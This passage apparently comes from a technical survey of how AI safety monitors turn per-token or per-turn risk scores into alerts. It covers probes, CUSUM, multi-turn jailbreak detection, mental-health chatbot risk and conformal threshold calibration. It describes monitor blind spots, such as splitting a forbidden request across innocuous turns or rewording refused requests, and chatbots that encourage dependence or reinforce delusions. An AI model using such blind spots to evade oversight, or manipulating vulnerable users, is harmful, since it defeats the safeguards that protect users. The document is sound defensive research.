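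The experiment varied only the training, so it does not show how much the moving average contributes once the probe is in use. It also does not measure delay, because an attempt counted as blocked if the probe raised an alert at any point in the reply, even after some of the harmful text had appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the probe look more effective than it is. They also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about texts as long as those in the Gemini experiment.

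Performance also depended on the length of the window. It improved as the window grew from a single token to about 16, then declined. Presumably, a window that is too short lets isolated spikes through, and one that is too long dilutes short hazards. The best length depends on how long the hazards are and how the scorer behaves, so it won't always be 16.

Training the probe directly on the highest average so far, which is closer to what triggers an alert, did worse than the weighted version. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such training adjusts the probe only at the position with the highest average, which can make learning difficult. A variant that introduced the maximum gradually also did worse.

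### False alarms that averaging does not remove

When logits are averaged, a spike on one token can still raise the window's score sharply, because logits have no upper limit. Suppose 15 tokens in a 16-token window have a logit of −1 (a probability of 27%) and one has a logit of 20. The average logit is 0.31, or a probability of 58%, so the single token pushes the window above 50%. Averaging the probabilities instead would give only 31%.

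In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), including two members of the original team, found that a few high-scoring tokens still caused false alarms in Anthropic's design, particularly when harmless text named dangerous organisms. They attribute this partly to the weighting, which concentrates training on the most suspicious window. They instead trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and added a penalty for scores that fluctuate within harmless exchanges.

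The next table shows the results for probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The measure summarises how many harmful exchanges a probe catches at false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, and a perfect probe scores 100.

| Training method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rolling mean, as in the selected Gemini probe | 56.5 | 70.1 |
| Anthropic's weighted 16-token windows | 65.4 | 78.9 |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 78.8 | 81.0 |
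| Eight highest windows, with the penalty | 82.2 | 81.7 |

The improvement in biology is large. In chemistry, the differences among the last three rows are about as large as the variation between training runs. Also applying the penalty to harmful exchanges did not help, probably because real hazards can come in several separate bursts.

One extreme token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it, so the eight highest windows could all rank there because of that token. Requiring several windows to support a verdict, as He and colleagues describe the method, is therefore a weaker condition than it sounds. The method's gain may come instead from training the probe on a larger part of each text. Averaging eight windows gave better results than averaging four or sixteen.

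The average of the eight windows is used only in training. In use, the probe relies on an exponential moving average, so an operator could adopt the improved probe without changing the alert rule. He and colleagues also tried different speeds for this moving average, with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Accuracy fell with each increase, both for their probe and for Anthropic's design. Their weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, which gives a slow average plenty of time to respond. They did not try an α below 0.1, so an even slower average might have done better.

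The ranking of the methods changed with the test. On a biology test that compared harmful exchanges with general WildChat conversations, the highest rolling mean scored 93.4 and the new method 96.0. On another test, where all the conversations were about biology and only some were harmful, the scores fell to 19.6 and 68.3. On the datasets that McKenzie and colleagues had used, where texts were only about 300 tokens long on average, probes that averaged scores over the whole text often did better than either method.

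He and colleagues acknowledge that long, harmless technical discussions can produce the same sustained scores as a real hazard, so averaging cannot filter them out. Their probe and most of the others they tested also flagged questions about how to advance in a video game where the player spreads a disease.

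## Experiments on risk that builds up over a conversation

A monitor that scores each turn separately can pass every turn of a hazardous conversation. A user might ask for a forbidden procedure in eight parts, each an ordinary technical question, then combine the answers. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define such a conversation by three conditions: it breaks a policy as a whole, no turn reaches the threshold when scored alone, and a score that also uses the earlier turns does reach a threshold. Their other examples include a user who rewords a refused request until the model gives way, and a series of harmless facts that together identify a person.

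An alert rule can help only if the turns in a hazardous conversation score higher than harmless ones. If each of eight turns scores 0.4 and harmless turns average 0.1, a rule that adds up the scores can catch the conversation even though no turn comes near a threshold of 0.7. If each turn scores 0.1, as a harmless one would, the scorer itself has to take the earlier turns into account.

### Why an average cannot grow with the number of turns

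Suppose n turns all score s, and turn i has a positive weight wᵢ. Their weighted average is

(w₁s + … + wₙs) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) = s(w₁ + … + wₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) = s,

so a hundred suspicious turns get the same result as one. If the scores differ, the average cannot exceed the highest of them. The same limit applies to rolling means and exponential moving averages.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives this proof and an example of its effect. The weights in the example rose from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, and the threshold was 0.7. Five of nine hand-written attacks scored only 0.3 to 0.5, although every user turn in them contained a suspicious phrase.

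### Peak-plus-accumulation scoring

Corll's alternative runs in a proxy, a program that passes messages between an application and a language model. It searches messages from users and tools for suspicious phrases. It does not read the model's replies, so it detects attempted attacks, whether or not they lead to hazardous output. Each category of phrase has a weight, such as 0.5 for telling the model that it is now in a different mode and 0.3 for claiming that an administrator has given permission. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The conversation's score is

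highest turn score + 0.45 × (matching turns / all scored turns) + bonuses,

again up to a maximum of 1, and the proxy blocks the request at 0.7 or more. The bonuses are 0.15 for each category after the first, 0.2 if scores rise over three or more turns in a row, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The repetition bonus is enough to block a request by itself, so the rule would probably also stop someone who pastes in four slightly edited drafts of the same letter.

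In Corll's example of a persistent attack, all four turns score 0.5. The conversation scores 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, so the proxy blocks it. If only the last of four turns matches, with a score of 0.3, the conversation scores 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41 and passes.

Despite its name, the formula does not accumulate risk as a conversation gets longer, because its second term depends on the share of turns that match, not their number. Twenty turns at 0.5 also score 0.95. When all turns score the same, the formula adds 0.45 to the average, which has the same effect as lowering the average's threshold from 0.7 to 0.25. Corll's comparison keeps that threshold at 0.7, so it does not show that the formula beats an average with a suitable threshold.

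Using a share also makes the rule strict on short conversations and lenient on long ones. Under the formula, a first message that scores 0.3 gets a total of 0.75, enough to block it. Corll avoids this by setting a minimum length, which is two user messages by default. But a two-message conversation with one message at 0.5 still gets 0.725, and the proxy blocks it. A conversation with eight harmless messages followed by six at 0.5 gets only 0.69 and passes, unless the six earn a bonus.

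Corll tested the rule on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations, but because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, most of its alerts there would be false. Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat, so the false alarm rate reflects real use fairly well, except that Corll excluded conversations with toxic turns.

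The detection rate is much weaker evidence. Corll built 579 of the attacks from sentences in a collection of adversarial prompts, choosing those that fit the rule's own categories. Of these, 179 repeat one category and 300 combine several, which are the patterns that score highly under the formula. Corll also built 60 conversations with a single suspicious turn and labelled them harmless, so the labels largely restate the rule. The remaining 100 attacks begin with harmless turns before the suspicious ones. The rule missed 15 of those, about twice the miss rate for the other attacks, because the harmless turns lowered the share of turns that matched.

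When the weight on the matching share rises from 0.375 to 0.4, recall jumps from 77.4% to 89.8%, which Corll calls a "phase transition". Corll explains that a conversation whose turns all score 0.3 reaches the threshold once the weight is 0.4, because 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The size of the jump therefore depends on how many such conversations the test set contains, and it is weak evidence of the best weight for real attacks.

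It is also unclear whether the final test used fresh data. Corll reports choosing the weight on one set of conversations and testing it on another. But the chart for choosing the weight lists the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations as the final test, and its results at a weight of 0.45 are identical to the final test's.

The rule caught none of the attacks in two other sets: SafeMTData, where the requests escalate gradually, and a collection of social-engineering attempts. Corll leaves both out of the main results because their wording is innocuous, so searching for phrases cannot detect the attacks. Every turn scored at or near zero, so changing the formula would not have helped.

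### CUSUM over the turns of a conversation

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor with a much better scorer on three datasets, including SafeMTData. The monitor looks for jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Before each reply, the monitor reads the internal activations of the model under attack, Qwen2.5-7B, after that model has processed the whole conversation so far. A small network turns these activations into a risk score r between 0 and 1.

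The monitor converts r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and feeds the result into the CUSUM recursion, with the average log-odds of harmless conversations as the reference level. Log-odds give a single confident score a lot of weight, since a score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, compared with 0.4 for a score of 0.6.

When the total enters an uncertain zone below the alarm level, the monitor simulates 16 three-turn continuations, eight with user messages from past attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. It raises the alarm early if the attack messages push the total much higher than the harmless ones do.

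| Test set | Size of the original set | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | about 30,700 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

The warning is how many turns the alarm comes before the first reply that at least two of three classifiers judge harmful. On XGuard-Train, the alarm comes an average of 1.11 turns early under this definition, but 1.53 turns late if one classifier's verdict is enough to make a reply harmful.

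The reported false alarm rates may underestimate those in real use. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, and the researchers replaced any in which a classifier flagged a turn. Matching the topics was a good precaution, but the replacements removed the borderline cases that are most likely to cause false alarms. The XGuard-Train conversations also average about five turns, and a CUSUM has more chances to raise a false alarm in longer conversations.

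Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the monitor and repeated the XGuard-Train test.

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |
| With attack continuations only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 turns |

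CUSUM made the monitor raise fewer false alarms, miss more attacks and react later. A higher threshold on single scores would have had the same three effects. Since the researchers did not match the false alarm rates, the comparison does not show that accumulating scores is better than raising the threshold.

The false alarm rate rose without simulated continuations, which is odd because the continuations add a second way to raise an alarm. If nothing else had changed, removing them could only have reduced false alarms. The versions must therefore differ in more than the alert rule. One likely reason is that the simulations also help to train the scorer.

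Some evidence suggests that the order of the turns matters. The full network ranked a random attack above a random harmless conversation 91% of the time, but only 63% of the time when the researchers shuffled the turns. A network that processed each turn separately did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. This last figure is hard to reconcile with another result, in which a version of the monitor that the researchers describe as reduced to single-turn classification still caught 83% of attacks and flagged 9.8% of harmless conversations.

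### Adding up signals or reading the whole conversation

Mishra and colleagues compared several ways of using earlier turns. Their simplest detector takes a weighted average of three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often. On eight-turn conversations generated from templates, this detector ranked a hazardous conversation above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

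A small recurrent network that learned to combine these and other signals did much better. It ranked 92% of pairs correctly on attacks written by people, although it was trained only on generated ones. Qwen3Guard, which read the full transcript and had no training on this task, ranked 99.7% correctly, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 ranked 70% correctly. A good model that reads the full transcript may therefore need no separate rule for accumulating risk, though it would have to process the transcript again. But the attacks and the harmless conversations in this test came from different collections, so differences in topic or style could have made them easier to tell apart.

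The recurrent network also did poorly on new kinds of attack. When the researchers trained it on four of five kinds and tested it on the fifth, it ranked only about 65% of pairs correctly on average.

Differences in conversation length can make such tests meaningless. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a public set of attacks, every gradual attack had three user turns, while every direct attack, used for comparison, had one. Counting turns therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and any rule that accumulates risk would look excellent on such data, even if its scores were random positive numbers.

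### When normal conversations decline too

A change detector needs a normal period for comparison, and some conversations do not have one. Şenol (2026) encountered this problem when testing CUSUM and similar detectors on 100-turn conversations in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. The study concerns declining answer quality rather than hazards.

In each conversation, a model had to track changing information, such as the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question at every turn. Şenol kept the difficulty constant in some conversations and changed it at set turns in others. The monitors averaged accuracy and other measures of quality over 20 turns, then passed the averages to the detectors. Şenol calibrated the detectors on the conversations of constant difficulty so that at most 5% of those conversations would trigger an alarm.

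Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even where the questions never became harder. It also fell in the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour. For accuracy, most detector settings had no threshold that met the 5% limit. For the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the changes within 33 turns.

As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell, its repeated replies to the same question became more alike in wording, so a monitor that treated varied wording as a warning sign would have reported an improvement. Agreement between the answers themselves fell, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost.

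The monitor's design contributed to the failure, because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and the earliest change came at turn 34. Şenol later tested a faster CUSUM on conversations where a correct summary replaced the history, which prevented the general decline. When it monitored accuracy, it caught 13 to 15 of 18 changes, depending on the model. Deployed systems usually cannot measure accuracy. When the CUSUM instead monitored a measure of coherence that doesn't require correct answers, it caught only 5 to 8.

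A single conversation also gives a monitor few observations. Şenol calculates that if a model starts at 80% accuracy, a single check of a 20-turn average can reliably detect a drop only if it is at least about 24 percentage points. In simulations where the monitor checked repeatedly, the drop had to be about 50 points, or about 20 if the monitor pooled six conversations. A hazard score can carry more information per turn than a right or wrong answer, so these figures do not apply directly to hazards. But a rule that uses one score per turn has far fewer observations than one that scores every token.

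### Risk to users in long conversations

Some chatbot conversations harm the user gradually, for example by encouraging dependence or reinforcing a delusion. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how individually harmless replies can add up to reinforcement. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) argues that detecting compulsive chatbot use requires the context of the conversation, because a single message gives only partial information. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates to address risk that emerges over time.

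A rule can count flagged replies in a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports at least one flag in 48% of trial conversations with GPT-5.5 and 47% of those with Claude Sonnet 5, but five or more flags in only 10% to 23%. With four companion chatbots, 77% to 93% of conversations had five or more. A five-flag rule distinguishes these groups much better than a one-flag rule, but it would need another condition to catch a single dangerous reply to someone in crisis.

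Flags on risky replies tend to come in groups. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or urging a user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. They ran the detectors on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in *DelusionEval* (2026), a collection based on transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. After a flagged reply, the next reply showed the same behaviour 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as replies did overall.

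This grouping would also appear if some conversations were bad throughout and others were fine, so it does not prove that risk builds up. False flags might also cluster, for instance in role-play. Akpinar and colleagues say that a single flag is not enough evidence of harm and that researchers still need to find out which patterns predict harm.

The results on ordinary conversations show why a single flag would make a poor alert. The same detectors flagged 1.5% of replies in a WildChat sample. If all those flags were false and independent, a rule requiring one flag would flag 14% of ten-reply conversations, and a rule requiring two would flag about 1%. The two-flag figure would be higher if false flags tended to occur in the same conversations.

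*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorts 810 simulated conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that persists, and a rise followed by recovery. A rule that flags scores rising above a conversation's own starting level suits gradual escalation. When escalation starts at the second turn, however, there are almost no earlier scores to compare against, so a fixed reference level from other conversations is safer.

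*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of message-level and conversation-level detection. It examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Ash's safety classifier checks users' messages for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. The researchers also had a language model judge each whole conversation four times.

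Psychologists reviewed 344 conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and confirmed a risk in 80. The classifier had caught another 456 of the judge's flagged conversations. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases that the judge found. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, so most were not misses by the whole system.

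One user explained a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, and later used only the code. The classifier did not flag the coded messages, but the chatbot, which had the earlier explanation in its context, understood them and offered help. Adding up the classifier's scores would not have caught those messages, because each looked harmless without the explanation.

The researchers also needed to limit the judge's false alarms. At first, one vote out of four was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists, but this produced more false alarms than they could keep reviewing, so the researchers raised the requirement to three votes. This is a count rule over repeated judgments of the same text, so it filters out unstable verdicts without waiting for more turns, though it still lets through any mistake the judge makes every time. In a random sample of 600 conversations,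 the three-vote rule caught all six real cases and flagged five of the other 594. With only six cases, however, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

Slingshot AI had calibrated its judge against psychologists' ratings, but other judges can be far less reliable. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with companion chatbots, and their false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90%. A model that hardly ever flags anything will also have a low false alarm rate, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good.

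A classifier can also score each new user message together with all earlier turns. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the health company Sword Health that does this, then has a second model check any message the classifier flags. In 662 conversations with simulated patients, the system caught 92% of the risky ones and flagged 15% of the safe ones, and it did no worse in longer conversations. The experiment compared chatbots with and without the whole safety system, so it does not show how much including the earlier turns helped.

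Five psychologists supplied the labels. When they disagreed about when the risk began, their labels were about two turns apart on average. That gap is longer than the average one-turn warning in the SafeDream tests, so a lead that short may depend on who marks the onset.

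## Setting the score and duration thresholds together

A longer duration removes false alarms, so the operator can lower the score threshold and catch hazards that never score very high. The operator therefore has to choose the two settings together, as a pair called the operating point. To do this, the operator can cap the false alarm rate and minimise misses, give each kind of error a weight, or set a limit that holds with a statistical guarantee.

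### Capping the false alarm rate

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes the cap as

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α,

where t is the threshold, R₁ is the share of hazardous cases flagged, R₀ is the share of harmless cases flagged and α is the highest acceptable value of R₀. For a compound rule, t stands for the pair of settings. The operator can try several durations, find the lowest threshold that keeps R₀ within α for each, and pick the duration that catches the most hazards. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, requiring three high scores in a row instead of one roughly halved the time needed to detect a weak hazard, but delayed the alert on an obvious one. A longer run brings an earlier alarm only if the lower threshold saves more time than the run takes to complete.

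The operator therefore has to check the delay as well as the misses. De Negri and colleagues found that monitors held to the same cap on false alarms can differ greatly in timing. Their probes were meant to warn that a model was about to start repeating itself until it reached its length limit. With the false alarm rate on healthy responses capped at 5%, most first alarms came before the loop began for two of the three models, but after it began for the third.

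A monitor that ranks cases well can still fail under a tight cap on false alarms. One of Gao's probes predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction an attacker had planted in its data. It ranked a harmful attempt above a harmless one 92% of the time, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 hazardous cases. Gao treated ten attempts at a task as one case, so one high score among the harmless attempts counted as a false alarm. With ten chances of a false alarm per case, the threshold has to be much stricter than one calculated per attempt.

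### Weighting the errors

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless look-alikes, such as questions about how a past data breach happened, at 2. They reasoned that attacks are very rare, so a probe should almost never flag ordinary prompts, but that occasionally flagging a look-alike is acceptable. However, the data for choosing thresholds contained no look-alikes, so the weight of 2 affected only the overall scores in the final test.

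These weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point counts as much as raising the miss rate by ten. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks, so these increases would add about 10,000 false alarms and 10 misses respectively. One miss therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, one miss would count as much as only 100. Using the same weights on another service may therefore change how many false alarms count as much as one miss.

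The team first gave misses a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The table shows how the change affected the design they selected, which uses a ten-token mean.

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short look-alikes flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
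| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the new weight would catch about eight more short attacks per million prompts but add about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the team also used the weights to choose among 100 trained copies of the probe.

### Tuning the threshold and the delay by cost

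In 2019, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tuned a threshold and a firing delay together for business processes by assigning costs to individual cases. A missed case incurs the full cost of the bad outcome. A case caught in time incurs the cost of the intervention plus any damage it fails to prevent. A false alarm incurs the cost of the intervention plus compensation for the harm it does, such as losing a customer after wrongly blocking a credit card.

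Suppose a bad outcome costs 10, an intervention costs 2 and compensation for a false alarm costs 5. If an immediate intervention prevents 60% of the damage, a caught case costs 2 + 4 = 6. The alarm saves 4 when it is correct and loses 7 when it is false, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad outcome is above 7/11, or 64%. If waiting for two more events reduces the damage prevented to 40%, a correct alarm saves only 2, and the chance must be above 7/9, or 78%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the extra events improve the prediction enough to make up for the damage that the later intervention fails to prevent.

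The researchers searched over thresholds from 0 to 1 and delays of one to seven consecutive high predictions, using cases held out from the predictor's training, and then measured costs on later cases. In the vast majority of settings, tuning the delay made no difference to the cost, often because the best delay found was one, which is the same as firing immediately. It almost never raised the cost, and it sometimes cut it by 20% or more, especially where costs rose and fell unevenly during a case.

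The results support searching over the duration, but not assuming that it should be longer than one step. They also show a risk of adding more settings, since some versions with separate thresholds for different stages of a case did worse on new cases than a single threshold. In several tests on Italian traffic fines, the single threshold was so high that no alarm fired, while the separate thresholds raised alarms that cost more than they saved.

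### A limit with a statistical guarantee

An observed false alarm rate of 0.1% does not ensure that the rate on future traffic will be that low. Schirmer and colleagues address this with conformal risk control, a method that leaves a margin for the limited size of the calibration data. Their scores measure safety, so their alarm fires when a score is too low. For a score that measures hazard, the procedure is as follows:

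1. Collect n harmless sequences, such as whole responses, and run the monitor over each one.
2. For each candidate threshold t, calculate R̂(t), the share of these sequences that the rule flags at any step.
3. Choose the lowest t that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R̂(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate per sequence.

If the rule flags k of the n sequences, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). This is the fraction flagged after adding one imaginary sequence that the rule also flags. With 9,999 sequences and a limit of 0.1%, the rule may flag at most nine, so the threshold goes just above the tenth-highest peak score. A new harmless sequence can cause a false alarm only if its peak is among the ten highest of all 10,000. If the new sequence is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of that is 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

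Even if the rule flags none of the sequences, the left side is 1/(n + 1). To bring this down to 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 harmless sequences. With fewer, the only permitted rule never raises an alarm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes the same limitation for guarantees about missed violations by AI agents. With too few examples of violations, the only rule that meets the limit blocks everything.

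Hazards mislabelled as harmless can make the threshold too strict. If five of the 9,999 sequences are really hazardous and have the highest scores, they use up five of the nine permitted flags, and the monitor will miss more hazards than necessary. Coarse scores can also make the threshold too strict. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests failure monitors for AI agents, 25 of 48 monitors calibrated to a 10% false alarm limit never raised an alert. So many successful runs had reached the highest possible risk level that flagging that level would have exceeded the limit.

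The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets. With 999 sequences and a threshold just above the highest peak, the true false alarm rate exceeds 0.1% about 37% of the time. A stronger version, which Schirmer and colleagues also test, keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence, usually at the price of a stricter threshold or more data. If the calibration sequences are independent, Gao gives the minimum number as

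log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. For 95% confidence, a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases, and a 0.1% limit needs the roughly 3,000 mentioned earlier. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao did not set a threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues also use the method to limit misses, calibrating on hazardous sequences and choosing the highest threshold that meets the limit. A single threshold may be unable to meet strict limits on both misses and false alarms.

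### Extending the guarantee to a compound rule

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the guarantee for errors that can only become rarer as a setting moves in one direction. A compound rule's false alarms meet this condition if the duration threshold stays fixed, because raising the intensity threshold can break up a run of high scores but never create one. A sequence that causes no false alarm at 0.7 will therefore not cause one at 0.8.

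To calibrate a compound rule, the operator can replace each sequence with one number, the highest threshold at which the rule would have fired. For a run rule, the operator finds the lowest score in every run of the required length and takes the highest of these. For the seven scores used earlier (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.2), this gives 0.65 for a rule that requires two in a row and 0.6 for one that requires three. For CUSUM with a fixed reference level, the number is the highest total. The procedure then works as before, with these numbers in place of the peak scores.

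This no longer works if the operator calibrates many pairs of thresholds and durations and deploys the one that catches the most hazards. A pair can appear to meet the limit because the calibration set happened to contain few sequences that trigger it. Such a pair also tends to have a low threshold, so it catches many hazards and is likely to be chosen. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without the one-directional condition, the actual error can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) attributes the guarantee to stability, which roughly means that leaving one case out of the calibration data hardly changes the chosen setting.

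*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a formula for the problem in a simple case. Suppose 100 threshold pairs each flag 1.5% of harmless responses, and the limit is 1%. With 2,000 calibration responses, each pair has about a 2% chance of appearing to meet the limit. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one pair does so is about 88%. Real pairs flag many of the same responses, so that chance is usually lower.

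They also prove an upper bound on the average excess, and this bound grows only slowly with the number of settings. With 100 settings and 100,000 responses, the bound is 0.56 percentage points, which is small relative to a 10% limit but too large to be useful for a 0.1% limit.

### A small grid of pairs

Suppose an operator wants to flag at most 1% of harmless responses, has 2,000 of them for calibration, and considers nine pairs of score and duration thresholds. The table shows, for a hypothetical monitor, how many of the 2,000 each pair flags and what share of hazardous responses it catches.

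| High scores in a row | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 flagged, 97% caught | 41 flagged, 94% caught | 17 flagged, 86% caught |
| 2 | 31 flagged, 95% caught | 18 flagged, 91% caught | 8 flagged, 80% caught |
| 4 | 16 flagged, 92% caught | 10 flagged, 85% caught | 3 flagged, 68% caught |

Six pairs flag 20 responses or fewer, and the best of these appears to be four in a row at 0.7. But a pair whose actual false alarm rate is 1% would flag 16 or fewer about 22% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the pair meets the limit.

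*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by testing each pair. The test assumes that the pair exceeds the limit, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of flagging so few responses if the pair's true rate were exactly 1%. The operator accepts the pair only if the p-value is low enough. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for running several tests, divides the accepted chance of error by the number of pairs. With nine pairs and an overall chance of 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.56%, which here means no more than nine flagged responses. Only two pairs pass, and the better one, two in a row at 0.9, catches 80% of hazards.

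The operator can do better by testing thresholds in order, since false alarms become rarer as the threshold rises. For each duration, the tests start at the strictest threshold and move down until one fails. Only the three starting points now require a correction, so each p-value can be as high as 1.7%, which allows ten flagged responses. Four in a row at 0.8 now passes and catches 85%. The guarantee covers all accepted pairs at once, so the operator can choose any of them, even using the same data.

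The operator could instead choose the duration on one half of the responses and calibrate the threshold on the other half with conformal risk control. If four in a row works best on the first half, the rule can flag at most nine of the remaining 1,000 responses. It should flag about eight at a threshold of 0.7, so this threshold would probably pass and catch 92%. However, conformal risk control's guarantee holds only on average, whereas the tests in the previous two paragraphs give 95% confidence.

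Considering more threshold pairs requires more data, but the amount grows more slowly than the number of pairs. With a 0.1% limit and 95% confidence, a pair that flags no harmless responses needs to be tested on about 3,000 of them if it is the only pair considered, or about 7,600 if it is one of 100 pairs and the Bonferroni correction is used.

### A plain threshold against e-process monitors

The best evidence that a simple rule can be enough comes from Schirmer and colleagues, who compared a single calibrated threshold with the monitors in *E-valuator* (2025). These monitors turn scores into an e-process, the running bet described earlier. A separate classifier for each step estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a bad sequence than in a good one. One version raises an alarm when the e-process reaches the level given by Ville's inequality. In the other, the alarm level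 is set from additional calibration data.

In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker Mistral model solved mathematics problems, and a separate model scored each step. On average, the plain threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The e-process monitors caught more of them, but much later. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers averaged delay only over the solutions each monitor caught, so a monitor that misses errors that are slow to show will seem faster.

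This objection does not apply to their test on FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor's data set, where the plain threshold caught the most harmful responses and caught them earlier. On chats where people tried to provoke harmful replies, the e-process monitor with the learned alarm level caught the most, but the plain threshold was again faster.

The scorer affected the share of unsafe sequences caught more than the rule did. That share was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scores came from a model trained for exactly this task, but stayed below 80% on the provoked chats, where the scores came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model.

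The e-process version based on Ville's inequality also exceeded its false alarm limit for the Mistral model when the limit was 5% or 10%. This can happen because the monitor estimates its odds from data, and errors in those estimates can make the bets unfair.

The e-process did better in *E-valuator*'s own tests. Plain scores sometimes caught as many failures, but only by exceeding the false alarm limit. Calibration may explain why the two results differ. *E-valuator* used the scores unchanged or recalibrated, whereas Schirmer and colleagues calibrated the threshold to the false alarm rate of the whole sequence.

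Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores how scores change over time. For example, a score of 0.6 may be normal at the start of a response but alarming later. They suggest setting a different threshold for each step with the method in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022), which can calibrate several thresholds at once. They also did not test a run rule or a count rule. Their experiments show that an elaborate way of accumulating evidence may not be worth its complexity, but not whether a simple duration condition would improve the plain threshold.

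### When the traffic or the model changes

All these guarantees assume that future sequences resemble the calibration data as closely as if the two had been shuffled together. A change in topics, users or document length breaks this assumption. One probe that Kramár and colleagues calibrated on short prompts flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts in the final test, but 82% of ordinary long ones.

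Smaller changes can also raise the false alarm rate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports on a guardrail that protects AI agents by comparing texts. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, because no false alarms in 192 replies would normally indicate a rate below about 1.5%. In Gao's agent tests, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%.

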